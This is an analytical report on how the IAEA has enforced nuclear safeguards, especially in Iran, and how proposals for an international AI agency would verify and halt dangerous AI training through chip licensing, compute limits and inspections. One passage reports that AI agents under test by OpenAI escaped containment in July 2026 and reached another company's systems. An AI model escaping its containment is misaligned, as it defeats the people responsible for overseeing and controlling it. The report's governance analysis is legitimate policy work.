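The Council took up the IAEA's report on 27 October. Russia and China voted against holding the discussion and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). No member can veto the Council's agenda, so the meeting went ahead. *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reported that Russia denied that the meeting was legal and that China criticised American policy. Either country could have vetoed any new measure against Iran.

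The old sanctions therefore apply again for the governments that accept snapback, but the UN has no working body to investigate breaches. Russia and China do not recognise the sanctions. After the 2006 report, by contrast, the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran within a year, and Russia and China voted for them.

### What inspectors cannot verify

Grossi's November report said that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency would have to say this whether the Iranian uranium was intact in a sealed tunnel, buried under a collapsed hall or on its way to a secret plant. The Board can report a state solely because the agency cannot rule out diversion, but this does not prove that the state has diverted material or is building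 a bomb.

The largest unknown is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA says it believes more than 200 kg of it remains at one site, which leaves up to 240 kg with no publicly known location. Some of it may no longer exist, and some may have been moved. On 13 June 2025 Araghchi told Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

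Iran also had 184 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20 per cent and about 6 tonnes enriched to up to 5 per cent. The 6 tonnes would be enough for about nine more bombs, at roughly 670 kg each, although enriching it would take about fifteen times as much work per bomb as enriching the 60 per cent stock.

Inspectors have never seen the new plant at Isfahan, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any uranium or centrifuges. In February 2026 Iran said that this plant too had been attacked, and the agency asked to see the design documents so that it could check the claim. It offered to read them at Iran's atomic energy headquarters in Tehran if a visit to the plant was impossible, but Iran did not agree.

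Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes about 125 separative work units (SWU) for each bomb, so even a small plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year could produce enough for one bomb in under seven weeks. By common estimates of the capacity of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, such a plant would need only about 200 of them. Iran had thousands of centrifuges installed before the war, and nobody outside the country knows how many others it had in storage.

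The agency cannot assess the damaged sites either. It judges that the June 2025 strikes affected seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material, including the plants at Natanz and Fordow and four facilities at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. Iran has sent no report on any of the seven.

### What the strikes destroyed and what they cost

Reuters reported that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment. The losses at Isfahan also matter, because Iran's known equipment for converting uranium was there and a bomb needs uranium metal. Before the war, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb within days at plants it already had running. It now has to repair those plants or use hidden ones.

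A preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days of the June 2025 strikes, estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Nobody had inspected the sites when officials made these estimates. The second attack came eight months after the first, which suggests that the governments responsible did not think the first had done enough.

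Before 13 June 2025, inspectors had measured 98 per cent of Iran's estimated stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By November 2026 they had not checked any of it for nearly a year and a half, although material of this kind should normally be checked every month. The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the uranium again, because comparing seals and camera footage with their old figures will not be enough. If some is missing, they may be unable to tell whether bombs destroyed it or Iran hid it.

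Defenders of the strikes can point out that the IAEA had already lost much of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. The agency lost track of centrifuge production in 2021, over four years before the strikes, and it never learned what had happened to the undeclared uranium. Inspectors could still accurately measure the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but this did not slow Iran down, and the stock grew by more than 40 kg a month.

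Without the strikes, outsiders would probably still know how much uranium Iran has, and Iran would have much more of it. Iran can no longer make a bomb quickly in its known plants, but a slower, secret effort would now be harder to detect. Whether the strikes were worthwhile depends mainly on whether Iran still has usable centrifuges and can reach its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors are best placed to find out.

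### The dispute over letting inspectors back

At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access and said inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). He had told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In a letter of 3 November, Iran said normal inspections could not resume while the American president kept threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. The danger was real, as American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November, the day before Grossi addressed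 the Board, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

Iran also says its enemies could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. It told the agency that information about its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", and it objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for such information (the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, an article on the opinion site Savage Minds, says Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive details to the United States and Israel. No public evidence shows that he did.

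The worry applies even if nobody leaks. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stock, "including the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". Those reports go to the Board and the Security Council, and the United States sits on both. If inspectors found the missing uranium and Grossi reported its location in full, the United States, which had bombed Iran twice, would learn where it was.

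This is a good reason to limit what the reports say, for example by having inspectors confirm quantities to the Board without naming a building, but not to stop inspections altogether. The Tehran research reactor's location is public, and Iran has kept inspectors out of it too. Iran's safeguards agreement also obliges it to arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. It arranged one in Cairo, then ended it.

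Israel and the United States bombed Iranian plants that inspectors had been visiting regularly. This is evidence against the claim in *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the American newspaper The Jewish Press, that openness is the surest protection against attack. Other governments may conclude that openness will not protect them, which would make them less willing to show inspectors their most valuable sites.

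Russia and China have objected mainly to the referral, which they say has no legal basis and risks politicising a technical matter. Since the Board must report any finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, their case depends on rejecting the June 2025 finding itself, which both voted against.

Grossi proposed a more gradual return. He told the Council in October that the two sides could revisit the Cairo agreement, and in his November report he asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". Iran has cooperated at Bushehr, where inspectors are preparing to verify used fuel before it goes into dry storage in 2027. But that plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, and inspectors learn nothing there about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

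Iran's conditions for inspections have changed. In September Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 29 November the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). On the first day of the 2025 war, Grossi had told the Board that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility and cited General Conference resolutions that call such attacks a violation of international law. A formal condemnation by the Board would need a majority of its members, including some of the 23 that had just voted to report Iran.

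## Whether the three cases give a fair picture of the agency

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are the IAEA's best-known cases because each broke its safeguards agreement and was found out. If another government considered building a secret enrichment plant but dropped the idea because it expected inspectors to find the plant, the IAEA's records on it would look the same as those on a government that never wanted a bomb. A history based on the three cases therefore leaves out any weapons programs the agency deterred.

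The files can also make the agency look better than it is, because a state whose cheating nobody notices counts as compliant. In its conclusions for 2024 on 31 states that had no Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA vouched only for declared material. Iran must have been one of them, since the only states for which the agency drew no conclusion had little or no nuclear material. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance.

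Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argued that a government caught working towards a bomb gives way more readily if it can deny that it ever did so, because it then avoids the political damage of backing down in public. Equipment with civilian uses makes such denials possible. If he is right, some of the best outcomes also go unnoticed, because they leave behind only an official denial.

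Punishment also affects which cases become famous. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), a book on why the non-proliferation system has worked better than experts expected, found that enforcement against violators has been inconsistent. In the chapter *Enforcement*, he finds that violators belonging to more non-proliferation agreements are less likely to face costly penalties. The cases that lead to years of sanctions thus tend to involve states that belong to few of these agreements, and those states may also be the hardest to influence.

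### How many countries have built a bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have all built their first bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Israel had probably built one already. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its bombs.

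No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. North Korea comes closest to an exception, but it separated much of the plutonium for its first weapons only after inspectors had left.

The Board has found six states in noncompliance, about 3 per cent of those with comprehensive agreements. That percentage makes the system look better than it is, because most states with such agreements could not have built a bomb if they had tried. A fairer comparison would include only countries with a substantial nuclear industry and some reason to want a weapon. Perhaps a few dozen countries qualify, but analysts would disagree about which ones.

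### Whether members seek bombs less often

Members of the NPT have sought nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but this could be true even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose 170 governments don't want a bomb and join, while ten others want one and stay out. Only non-members would then seek nuclear weapons, even though the treaty had not changed anyone's plans.

The treaty's actual membership is more mixed, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. Some governments never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology, and then found that inspections hindered them. Others inherited membership from a previous government and could not leave without alarming other countries. The treaty can restrain only governments that would otherwise seek a bomb, and those governments have good reason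 to hide it.

Thirteen earlier statistical studies had looked for a link between membership and proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the joining problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with very similar non-members, treating each country in each year as a separate case. In this matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. Membership also made countries less likely to acquire a bomb.

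Matching can allow only for differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no available data can settle it. Reclassifying a handful of cases can also change the findings, because few countries have ever had weapons programmes and researchers often have to guess when a secret one began or ended.

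The estimate is also hard to use for judging the IAEA because it covers everything that comes with membership, including the legal promise, access to foreign technology, the threat of penalties and the inspections. Nearly all members without nuclear weapons are under safeguards, so comparing members with non-members cannot isolate the inspectors' contribution.

### Pressure from above and reassurance among neighbours

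Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that the treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated. In their account, the superpowers could coerce a few reluctant states only because most others complied voluntarily, and the others complied partly because they expected the superpowers to restrain their rivals. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and concluded that the system had substantially reduced proliferation.

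Coe and Vaynman's data are better evidence for how the superpowers behaved than for the size of the effect, which follows from their theory. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), also thought that Coe and Vaynman had neglected the wider Cold War, and that Soviet worries about a nuclear-armed West Germany and the superpowers' new ability to destroy each other mattered more than they allowed. If Coe and Vaynman are right that great-power cooperation is essential, the system's past success is a poor guide to its future, because Russia now uses its veto to protect North Korea. In September 2026, Russia and China also vetoed a resolution on a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions on Iran.

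Kaplow puts more weight on what governments learn about each other. In an earlier working paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2014), he argued that each government will comply only if enough others do. For example, a government might forgo the bomb as long as at least nine of its ten neighbours do the same. It would tolerate one cheat but start its own programme if it discovered a second. His analysis of violations supported the prediction that states cheat more when they see more cheating. *Compliance*, a chapter of his book, reports similar results and finds the same reasoning in Japan's debates about building a bomb.

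But violations could cluster for other reasons. The Khan smuggling network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the three programmes could advance at about the same time without any government copying another.

If Kaplow's mechanism is real, inspectors matter even in countries that would never cheat, because their reports reassure the neighbours. But exposing a violation can also weaken other governments' restraint, which complicates the standard proposed in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026). The paper argues that analysts should judge the treaty and the agency by how well they detect violations, since neither has the power to enforce compliance. By that standard, Iraq before 1991 was a failure and North Korea up to 2003 was a success, because inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration and gave other governments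 grounds to act.

Detection is a fairer test of the IAEA than the number of nuclear-armed states, but the agency does not do especially well on it. Nine serious cases have reached the Board since 1991, and the agency's own work first exposed only two of them, North Korea and Egypt. The others came to light through a war, an exile group, Israeli action or the state's own admission. South Korea made its admission because it was preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, so the agency's rules helped expose that case.

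### Taiwan: inspectors and an ally with leverage

Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970. It lost its place in the IAEA after the UN recognised the government in Beijing in 1971, but inspections continued under an arrangement that included the United States. Canada had sold Taiwan a research reactor of the kind that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The reactor began operating in 1973, and engineers at the institute that housed it built a small reprocessing laboratory.

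By 1976 inspectors had found discrepancies in the accounts for the reactor's used fuel, and American intelligence suspected that Taiwan was preparing to separate plutonium. The United States, which supplied Taiwan's weapons and the fuel for the nuclear power stations Taiwan was building, pressed it to stop, and in September 1976 Taiwan promised not to reprocess. When doubts continued, the United States sent its own specialists in 1977 and had Taiwan close the laboratory.

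The inspectors' findings let American officials confront Taiwan with evidence that did not depend on spies. But the agency could not have threatened Taiwan's arms supplies or electricity, and the United States could probably have made the same demands using only its own intelligence.

Taiwan broke the promise in the 1980s, when scientists at the institute secretly began building another facility for separating plutonium. This time the crucial information came from Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a long-standing CIA informant, who left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then made Taiwan shut the reactor down and abandon the work. Taiwan's leaders maintained that they had never intended to build a bomb. Pauly thinks this kind of denial makes it easier for a government to give way.

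Taiwan broke its commitments while under safeguards, as Iraq, North Korea and Iran did. The outcome differed because Taiwan depended for protection on the United States, which was willing to use that leverage twice.

### South Africa: proving that the bombs were gone

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, using highly enriched uranium from a plant outside safeguards, and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up after taking office in 1989. Technicians dismantled the weapons and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement came into force that September.

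Inspectors had no part in this decision. De Klerk cited the end of the Cold War, the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and the settlement in neighbouring Namibia, which removed the threat the bombs were meant to deter. He also wanted to end his country's isolation. Many observers suspect that the white minority government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. American pressure had a more limited effect earlier, helping to keep South Africa from openly revealing its weapons, according to Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum.

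The agency had to check that South Africa had declared all of its uranium. South Africa did not at first say that some of it came from bombs. Inspectors had been at work for more than a year when de Klerk told parliament about the weapons in March 1993. The IAEA then brought in weapons specialists. South Africa had destroyed its bomb designs, but it kept detailed operating records from the enrichment plant and let inspectors go where they asked. Early calculations suggested that the plant should have made more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. After working through the records, the agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Inspectors also examined leftover weapon parts and watched workers disable two unused test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

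Iraq faced the same problem and could not prove that it had disarmed. South Africa had better records and a government that wanted inspectors to succeed, and no powerful country wanted them to find that it had not disarmed. So the agency can show convincingly that a weapons programme has ended if the state helps and other governments are ready to believe the result.

South Africa also shows how statistics can mislead. After 1991 it counts as a treaty member that does not seek nuclear weapons, but it had given up its weapons before it joined.

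### Other reasons not to build a bomb

Alliances explain some restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection and stood to lose it if they built bombs. But Britain and France built bombs despite having American protection, and Taiwan began its programme while it still had a defence treaty with the United States. Brands asks how much of exposed allies' restraint came from the promise to defend them and how much from the American troops on their soil. A protector with troops and leverage still needs to know what its ally is doing, and inspectors can help with that.

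Export controls have made secret programmes slower and more expensive, but they did not stop Pakistan from buying centrifuge parts or Khan from reselling the technology. These controls are hard to separate from inspection, because the treaty requires exporters to insist on safeguards, and inspectors check that the buyer uses the goods as promised.

Many countries cannot afford a nuclear weapon, although Pakistan and North Korea both built one while poor. The simplest explanation for why most countries have none is that they are not interested in having one. Sweden seriously studied building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s and had largely given up the idea before comprehensive safeguards existed.

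Interest is difficult to judge from what officials say, though. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a remark by Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." In those years, his navy was secretly developing uranium enrichment outside safeguards. Interest can also change if a neighbour starts a programme. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections of each other's nuclear plants in 1991, so each could check that the other was not developing weapons. If Kaplow is right, some of the apparent lack of interest depends on inspections in other countries.

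### How much credit inspection can claim

If Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is roughly right, the treaty and everything attached to it have prevented a substantial number of weapons programmes, but no study supports a percentage for inspection's share of the credit. Inspection probably contributed less than American pressure in countries such as Taiwan, where the United States could stop a programme with or without the agency's findings. Its share may be larger among wary neighbours that no great power controls, but the evidence there is mostly about what governments believed, and much of it is indirect.

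A count of bombs also overstates some of the restraint. Kaplow found that the treaty slowed the spread of weapons but also helped countries acquire the ability to build them. Japan has no bomb, but it has enrichment technology and tonnes of separated plutonium under IAEA inspection.

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often safeguards fail, but much better evidence of what inspectors can do against a government that resists them and can bear the consequences. Taiwan and South Africa do not contradict that evidence, because Taiwan could not bear the consequences and South Africa had stopped resisting.

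## What proposals for an AI agency take from the IAEA

*Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI systems and compared it to the IAEA. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under the agency, which could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", as quoted in Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. The agency could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system.

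The IAEA can inspect and audit, but it cannot tell a state how to run a declared plant, so the post's proposal that an AI agency could restrict deployment went beyond the IAEA's own powers. The post did not explain who would make a company or a government obey.

Other early supporters included UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Pope, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thought the idea drew so much criticism partly because nobody had yet worked it out in detail.

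### What leaders asked for in 2026

Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. News reports do not quote either of them mentioning the IAEA. Altman said that AI companies should not make the most important decisions alone and that governments would have to cooperate. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing AI models, better verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. None of these proposals would let an international body stop a company.

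Amodei would give that power to national governments. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based its proposal on American aviation regulation. Outside auditors would test the largest models, and the government could have an unsafe release "blocked or reversed" (quoted in Coin Insider). The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objected that the international part of his plan extended only to a coalition of democracies, although he describes dangers that would affect every country.

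The United States opposed any new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). China's ambassador supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation but said each country should be free to choose its own AI technology.

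Finland and Norway came closest to asking for an IAEA for AI. On 21 September their leaders, Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, meaning the most capable models at any given time. They urged UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Guterres welcomed the call the same day. Anews reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. Stubb also preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*).

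An institution with only those three functions would be weaker than the IAEA, whose Board can at least find a state in breach and report it. The call also set no thresholds and created no agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders had endorsed it, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France, four of the five countries with a Security Council veto.

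In October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body with a narrower task. It would keep a register of serious incidents and set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The scientists also wanted developers to keep new models of this kind disconnected from outside networks at first.

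### Who would find a breach, and what would follow

Four longer proposals give more detail on enforcement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries. Belfield's would check companies and data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would work through control of AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in 2025 to prevent anyone from building it.

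| Proposal | Main power | Who finds a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certifying countries | The agency | Other governments restrict trade |
| Belfield | Verifying companies' conduct | National regulators and the agency | Regulators halt the work; exporters withhold chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Licensing chips and their use | Auditors and regulators | Chips refuse to run; regulators seize them or impose fines |
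| MIRI | Banning large-scale training | The agency or a member government | Sanctions, then sabotage or force by member governments |

**Certifying countries.** Trager and colleagues' agency would certify countries whose laws and regulators met an international standard, and would leave each country to police its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. The proposal borrows from the bodies that set rules for civil aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. These trade penalties would not need a Security Council vote, so no permanent member could veto them. But each government would have to accept losing business with the uncertified country, which might be its largest trading partner.

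*Look to the Skies* also recommends aviation as a model, but because it separates safety rules from commercial disputes. In 1944 the United States and Britain could not agree on who should control air routes, so negotiators left that to later deals between pairs of countries and agreed on shared rules for matters such as weather reports and pilots' licences. The UN's aviation agency still sets such standards, and national regulators enforce them. Pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them, and similar protection might encourage AI companies to admit to near misses. Amodei instead borrowed the idea of a national regulator that can ground aircraft.

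**Verifying companies' conduct.** Belfield starts with national rules, under which a company would tell its government before a very large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. In 2024 the usual threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times his figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Regulators could halt a run that broke the rules and penalise the company or the data centre.

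An international agency would then check that countries were applying these rules. It might first compare companies' published promises with independent test results. Later it could monitor data centres remotely and send inspectors. For example, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about the computation.

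For countries that refused, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This resembles the rule in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty against exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states without safeguards. It also brings his plan closer to Trager and colleagues', because in both the agency would decide whether to certify a country and other governments would restrict trade with uncertified ones. Belfield's import restriction would have least effect on a country that makes its own chips.

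**Licensing and halting by hardware.** Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent forbidden training runs instead of punishing them afterwards. They would limit how many operations a chip can contribute, restrict how chips connect to each other, and require sellers to check who their customers are. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working after a set amount of use unless it receives a new licence code. Auditors would examine supply chains and computing records, and regulators would seize illicit chips or fine data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often call for closer scrutiny of training runs above an initial limit of 10²⁵ operations. They suggest that experts meet regularly to revise the limit, because better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

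Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their proposal to taxation, in which an employer withholds income tax before paying wages and the tax office audits accounts and collects what is still missing. Chips that need a licence would put an AI agency in a different position from the IAEA, because inaction would stop the work, much as inaction by the Security Council brought back sanctions on Iran under snapback. But the rest of the comparison depends on a tax office backed by courts and police. A regulator can seize chips from a company in its own country, but no international body could seize them from an unwilling state. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the political will and some of the hardware do not exist yet.

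**Ordering a halt.** MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and restrict some AI research. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced it, and members would gather their AI chips at monitored sites. If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, member governments could use sanctions and other pressure, and as a last resort cyberattacks, seizure or military force. They could also act against countries outside the treaty.

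The IAEA's Statute contains nothing comparable, although Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear plants without the Security Council's permission. MIRI's draft would at least settle in advance what might provoke an attack, but it could not make every such attack lawful, because the UN Charter's limits on the use of force override other treaties. A country that never joined would also not have accepted any of the draft's limits.

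All four plans therefore rely on other governments to coerce an unwilling state, as the IAEA does. They differ mainly in whether governments agree on the penalty beforehand. Ivonne A-Baki, one of Grossi's rivals for the post of UN Secretary-General, wants governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. In an interview reported in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she conceded that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem, but did not commit to changing which countries hold vetoes.

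### Do governments agree on the danger?

Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. The first is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the agency in 1957, but have not agreed on the danger of AI. He replies that the main powers already see advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models would produce the missing evidence.

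Events since then support only part of this answer. The evidence of danger has become stronger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A UN scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. But the US executive order that Belfield counted among the foundations of international rules is no longer in force, and the US government opposes a global agency. The disagreement is now at least as much about who should manage the danger as about whether it exists.

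### Can anyone inspect software?

Nuclear inspectors deal with scarce materials and large plants, while anyone with a trained AI model can copy it and send it abroad. *Look to the Skies* concludes that nuclear-style verification of AI would be nearly impossible. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

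Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but says that training one is a physical process. He estimated that, if past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. He adds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the specialised nuclear goods under export control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

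This is a good answer for training, though Belfield acknowledges that it would be much weaker if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power or across many small sites. It is a poor answer once a model exists, because copying a model leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall that inspectors may notice. When Belfield was writing, no AI company met the security level that the research organisation RAND thought likely to stop organised criminals, let alone a hostile state.

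### Did the IAEA fail?

A critic whom Belfield quotes wrote in 2023 that the IAEA had "already failed" as a model. Belfield replies that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for breaches. Only the monitoring concerns breaches, and the agency's own work first exposed just two of the nine serious cases that have reached its Board since 1991. But the critic's verdict is also too sweeping, because inspectors were right about North Korea's false declaration and about Iraq in 2003.

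Belfield also points out that the IAEA's first safeguards rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that an AI agency could also start small and grow. Governments did widen the IAEA's right to inspect in stages, up to the Additional Protocol of 1997, but the penalties in its Statute have hardly changed since 1957. The IAEA's history therefore gives some reason to hope that a weak AI agency would get better access over time, but it offers no example of such an agency gaining the power to compel a state.

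The comparison also confuses two of the IAEA's jobs, safeguards and safety. Belfield likens shared methods for testing AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", but safeguards do not check whether a plant is safe. National regulators judge safety, and the IAEA's safety standards are mostly advisory. An agency that approved or rejected AI models on safety grounds would have a power that nuclear inspectors lack.

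### Is there enough time?

Building an agency gradually also takes a long time. Governments agreed on the model for comprehensive safeguards more than seventeen years after Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency, and Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take "years or decades". Anthropic has said that a pause would require several leading AI companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It noted that earlier arms-control regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes this passage and describes the history of arms control as an inadequate model.

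IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives examples of governments acting faster. They created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s and set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Both began as groups of mostly rich countries that broadly agreed on the problem, and neither had to send inspectors into a rival's most secret facilities. These examples are better precedents for setting up an organization quickly than for verifying that the United States and China have both stopped a training run. The UN planned an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

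## How the enforcement record applies to stopping dangerous AI development

Inspectors can rarely account for all the material at a large plutonium plant, but they could count AI chips exactly, and a data centre with thousands of chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical methods of controlling AI hardware and judged that governments could already use on-site inspection and power monitoring, the latter at least for rough detection. An AI agency might therefore track chips more accurately than the IAEA tracks nuclear material, but it would first have to decide how many chips to allow.

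### No agreed significant quantity

MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to an AI version of the IAEA's significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb. Its text appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s' worth of computing capacity without monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their theoretical speed, would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a single training run.

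Scher and colleagues call such numbers best guesses, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The numbers would also go out of date. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1977, but each year better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third of what it was the year before. To give the same assurance, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

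Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing than before. That would work for progress that developers reveal, but a secret improvement would leave the limit too high. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. The agency would then have to monitor what researchers work on, which is much harder than counting equipment.

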